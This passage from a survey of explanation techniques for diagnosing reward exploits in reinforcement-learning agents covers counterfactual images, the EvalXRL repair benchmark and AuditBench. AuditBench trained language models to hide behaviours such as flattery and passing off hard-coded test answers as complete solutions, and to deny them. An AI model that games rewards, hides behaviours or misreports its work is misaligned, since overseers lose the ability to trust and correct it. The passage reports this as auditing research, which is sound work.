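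Sixty people first watched both agents play a full game. Half then studied 20 counterfactual states, ten for each agent. The other half saw real frames that were similar to the originals but had led the agent to act differently. The software charted which objects each person thought the agents were using, and participants were then asked about the fault again.

| | Edited pictures | Similar real frames |
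|---|---|---|
| Identified the faulty agent before explanations | 57% | 63% |
| Identified the faulty agent after explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Named the hidden object after explanations | 60% | 17% |

No one in the first group had named the hidden object after watching the videos alone. Both groups followed the same procedure and saw the same chart at the end, so the difference between them probably came from the pictures. The similar frames often differed from the originals in many ways, which made it hard to see what had changed the agent's action. The fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant, so it only weakly suggests that a poor explanation can be worse than none.

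This is better evidence for finding a feature than most saliency studies provide, but the conditions were favourable. The fault was in the agent's view of the game, not in the reward, and people chose the cause from four options. Olson and colleagues also adjusted the generative network for the faulty agent to make the network's edits easier to see, which someone investigating a real policy would not know in advance to do.

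Later work suggests understanding an agent may not be enough to make good decisions about it. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that another method of generating counterfactual images helped people understand agents' strategies but did not help them choose the right agent for a particular task.

In the warehouse, the designers could have a network generate the smallest edit to the picture that would make the robot walk past bay 3. If the edit erased the painted marker, they would have a specific possible cause to test. But the edit might show a scene that is impossible in the simulator. Olson and colleagues' network, for example, once drew two submarines in a game that has only one. Editing the picture also could not reveal the "already paid" flag.

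### EvalXRL: judging explanations by repairs

People can identify a fault without knowing how to fix it. The Reward Design Agent experiments did measure repairs, but mainly compared two ways of informing a language model. Rachum and colleagues want to compare many techniques by measuring repairs. In their proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, a code-writing language model receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method. The model can apply the method as often as its budget allows, change the code, retrain the agent and submit a repair.

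Several of the planned faults are exploits. In a traffic simulation, for example, the lights switch back and forth rapidly, which increases the number of cars passing per second but makes the queues longer. Other faults, such as a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 or a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, don't involve loopholes, so the coder can't assume that the reward is the cause.

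The score measures how much of the lost performance the repair recovers:

score = (P_after − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

P_broken is the faulty agent's performance, P_after is its performance after the repair, and P_clean is the performance of a fault-free agent. The program limits the score to between 0 and 1. If the warehouse robot makes no deliveries before the repair and six afterwards, and a fault-free robot makes eight, the score is 6/8 = 0.75.

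The choice of performance measure is crucial when a policy exploits its reward. Suppose the benchmark used the draft reward, under which the looping robot earns 170 and the intended policy 86. A robot that stood still all day would earn −10 and score (−10 − 170) / (86 − 170) = 2.14, which the limit would reduce to a perfect 1. A case like this needs a scoring function separate from the agent's reward, which Rachum and colleagues allow.

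A good coder might repair many agents without help, so every fault has a no-method baseline, in which the coder has the source code and the agent but no explanation method. If the coder scores 0.60 at baseline and 0.75 with reward bars, only the 0.15 difference is attributed to the bars. A "cheat oracle" gives the coder a written description of the fault. A low score with the oracle would mean that the repair itself is difficult.

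Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make the coder do significantly worse than the baseline on at least one fault. They expect this when a method draws attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. In the warehouse, HIGHLIGHTS clips of the robot passing an obstacle might lead the coder to rewrite the collision rules. To test this, they plan to remove the limits on the score, because otherwise harmful and useless repairs would both count as 0.

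EvalXRL, published in August 2026, presents a design without results and leaves the pilot to a follow-up paper. No pilot results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

Even good results would not directly measure how well a technique locates the cause, because the coder never has to name it. If the coder cut the pickup bonus to 0.5 and the retrained robot made eight deliveries, the repair would score 1 even though the flag at bay 3 was still broken. Rachum and colleagues considered scoring whether the coder had found the root cause, but thought this would be too subjective. That seems overcautious for planted faults, because the experimenters know which term and feature are responsible and could at least check whether the coder names them.

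### AuditBench: good tools that don't help

A related experiment on language models suggests that the prediction about harmful methods is realistic. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting them. The 14 behaviours included flattering users and passing off hard-coded test answers as complete solutions.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the 13 conditions.

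| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the model continues a passage without the usual chat format. When the investigator had to write the passages itself, this tool and two similar ones gave success rates of about 35%, no better than chat alone.

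A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator sometimes didn't use the tool at all, as in two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper.

Other tools distracted the investigators. When they read the test summaries, they questioned the model only about a third as often as investigators that could only chat with it, and many pursued irrelevant ideas from the summaries. The honesty tool often made models report faults they didn't have.

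In other cases, the investigator saw good evidence but didn't know how to interpret it. For a model that hard-coded test answers, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the hard-coding. Similarly, in the ASQ-IT study, people watching highlight clips abandoned correct ideas about what triggered a fault.

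Internal tools helped on some models. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successes from one of 16 runs to eight, although several other tools reached 14 or 15. On the hardest models to investigate, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These models had learned their behaviour from examples or documents, not by discovering an exploit during reinforcement learning. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator might use the tools better. Still, the helper model's success suggests that, instead of giving an investigator only a saliency tool, the warehouse team could write a script that blurs every bay in turn and lists how much blurring each one changes the robot's choice.

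### The techniques side by side

No study has tested all these techniques on the same exploit, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on separate studies. It covers only how well each technique finds the cause of an exploit. Some techniques with weak evidence here are useful for other purposes, such as judging an agent's skill.

| Technique | Names the reward term? | Names the environment feature? | Access needed | Typical miss | Evidence |
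|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return ceiling and success count | No | No | Reward function and simulator state | An exploit mixed with real successes | Good for raising the alarm, but doesn't look for a cause |
| Log of reward terms | Yes, if the terms are separate | No | Reward code | A term that pays for both good and bad behaviour | Moderate: real cases, but no test with a planted exploit |
| Recordings next to rewards | Usually | If it is visible | Recordings with rewards for each step | Hidden variables and rare episodes | Moderate: well-known cases and a small repair experiment |
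| Value map | No | Only a location | Critic and simulator | High estimates in places the policy never visits | Weak |
| Component values | Yes | Sometimes a location | Separate reward terms and a policy to run | A fault that the value function predicts correctly | Good for naming priorities, untested on exploits |
| Forecast of rewards over time | Only with separate terms | No | Retraining, or many runs of the policy | An exploit with a normal-looking rhythm | Weak |
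| HIGHLIGHTS clips | No | Only if a clip shows it | Q-values and simulator | A loop in which one wrong step costs little | Weak: most tests measure judgements of skill |
| Alternative outcomes | Together with reward bars | No | A simulator that can rewind | An action that the policy quickly reverses | Weak alone, better with reward bars |
| Saliency map | Only with component values | A region of the picture | Network and its observations | Several features in the same place | Mixed: revealed planted hints but misled people about goals |
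| Counterfactual states | No | If it is visible | Network and a trained picture generator | Small objects and features outside the picture | Promising, but from one small study of a hidden object |
| Intervention test | Yes, once suspected | Yes, once suspected | Editable reward and simulator, often retraining | A change that affects two possible causes | Strongest, because it tests the cause directly |
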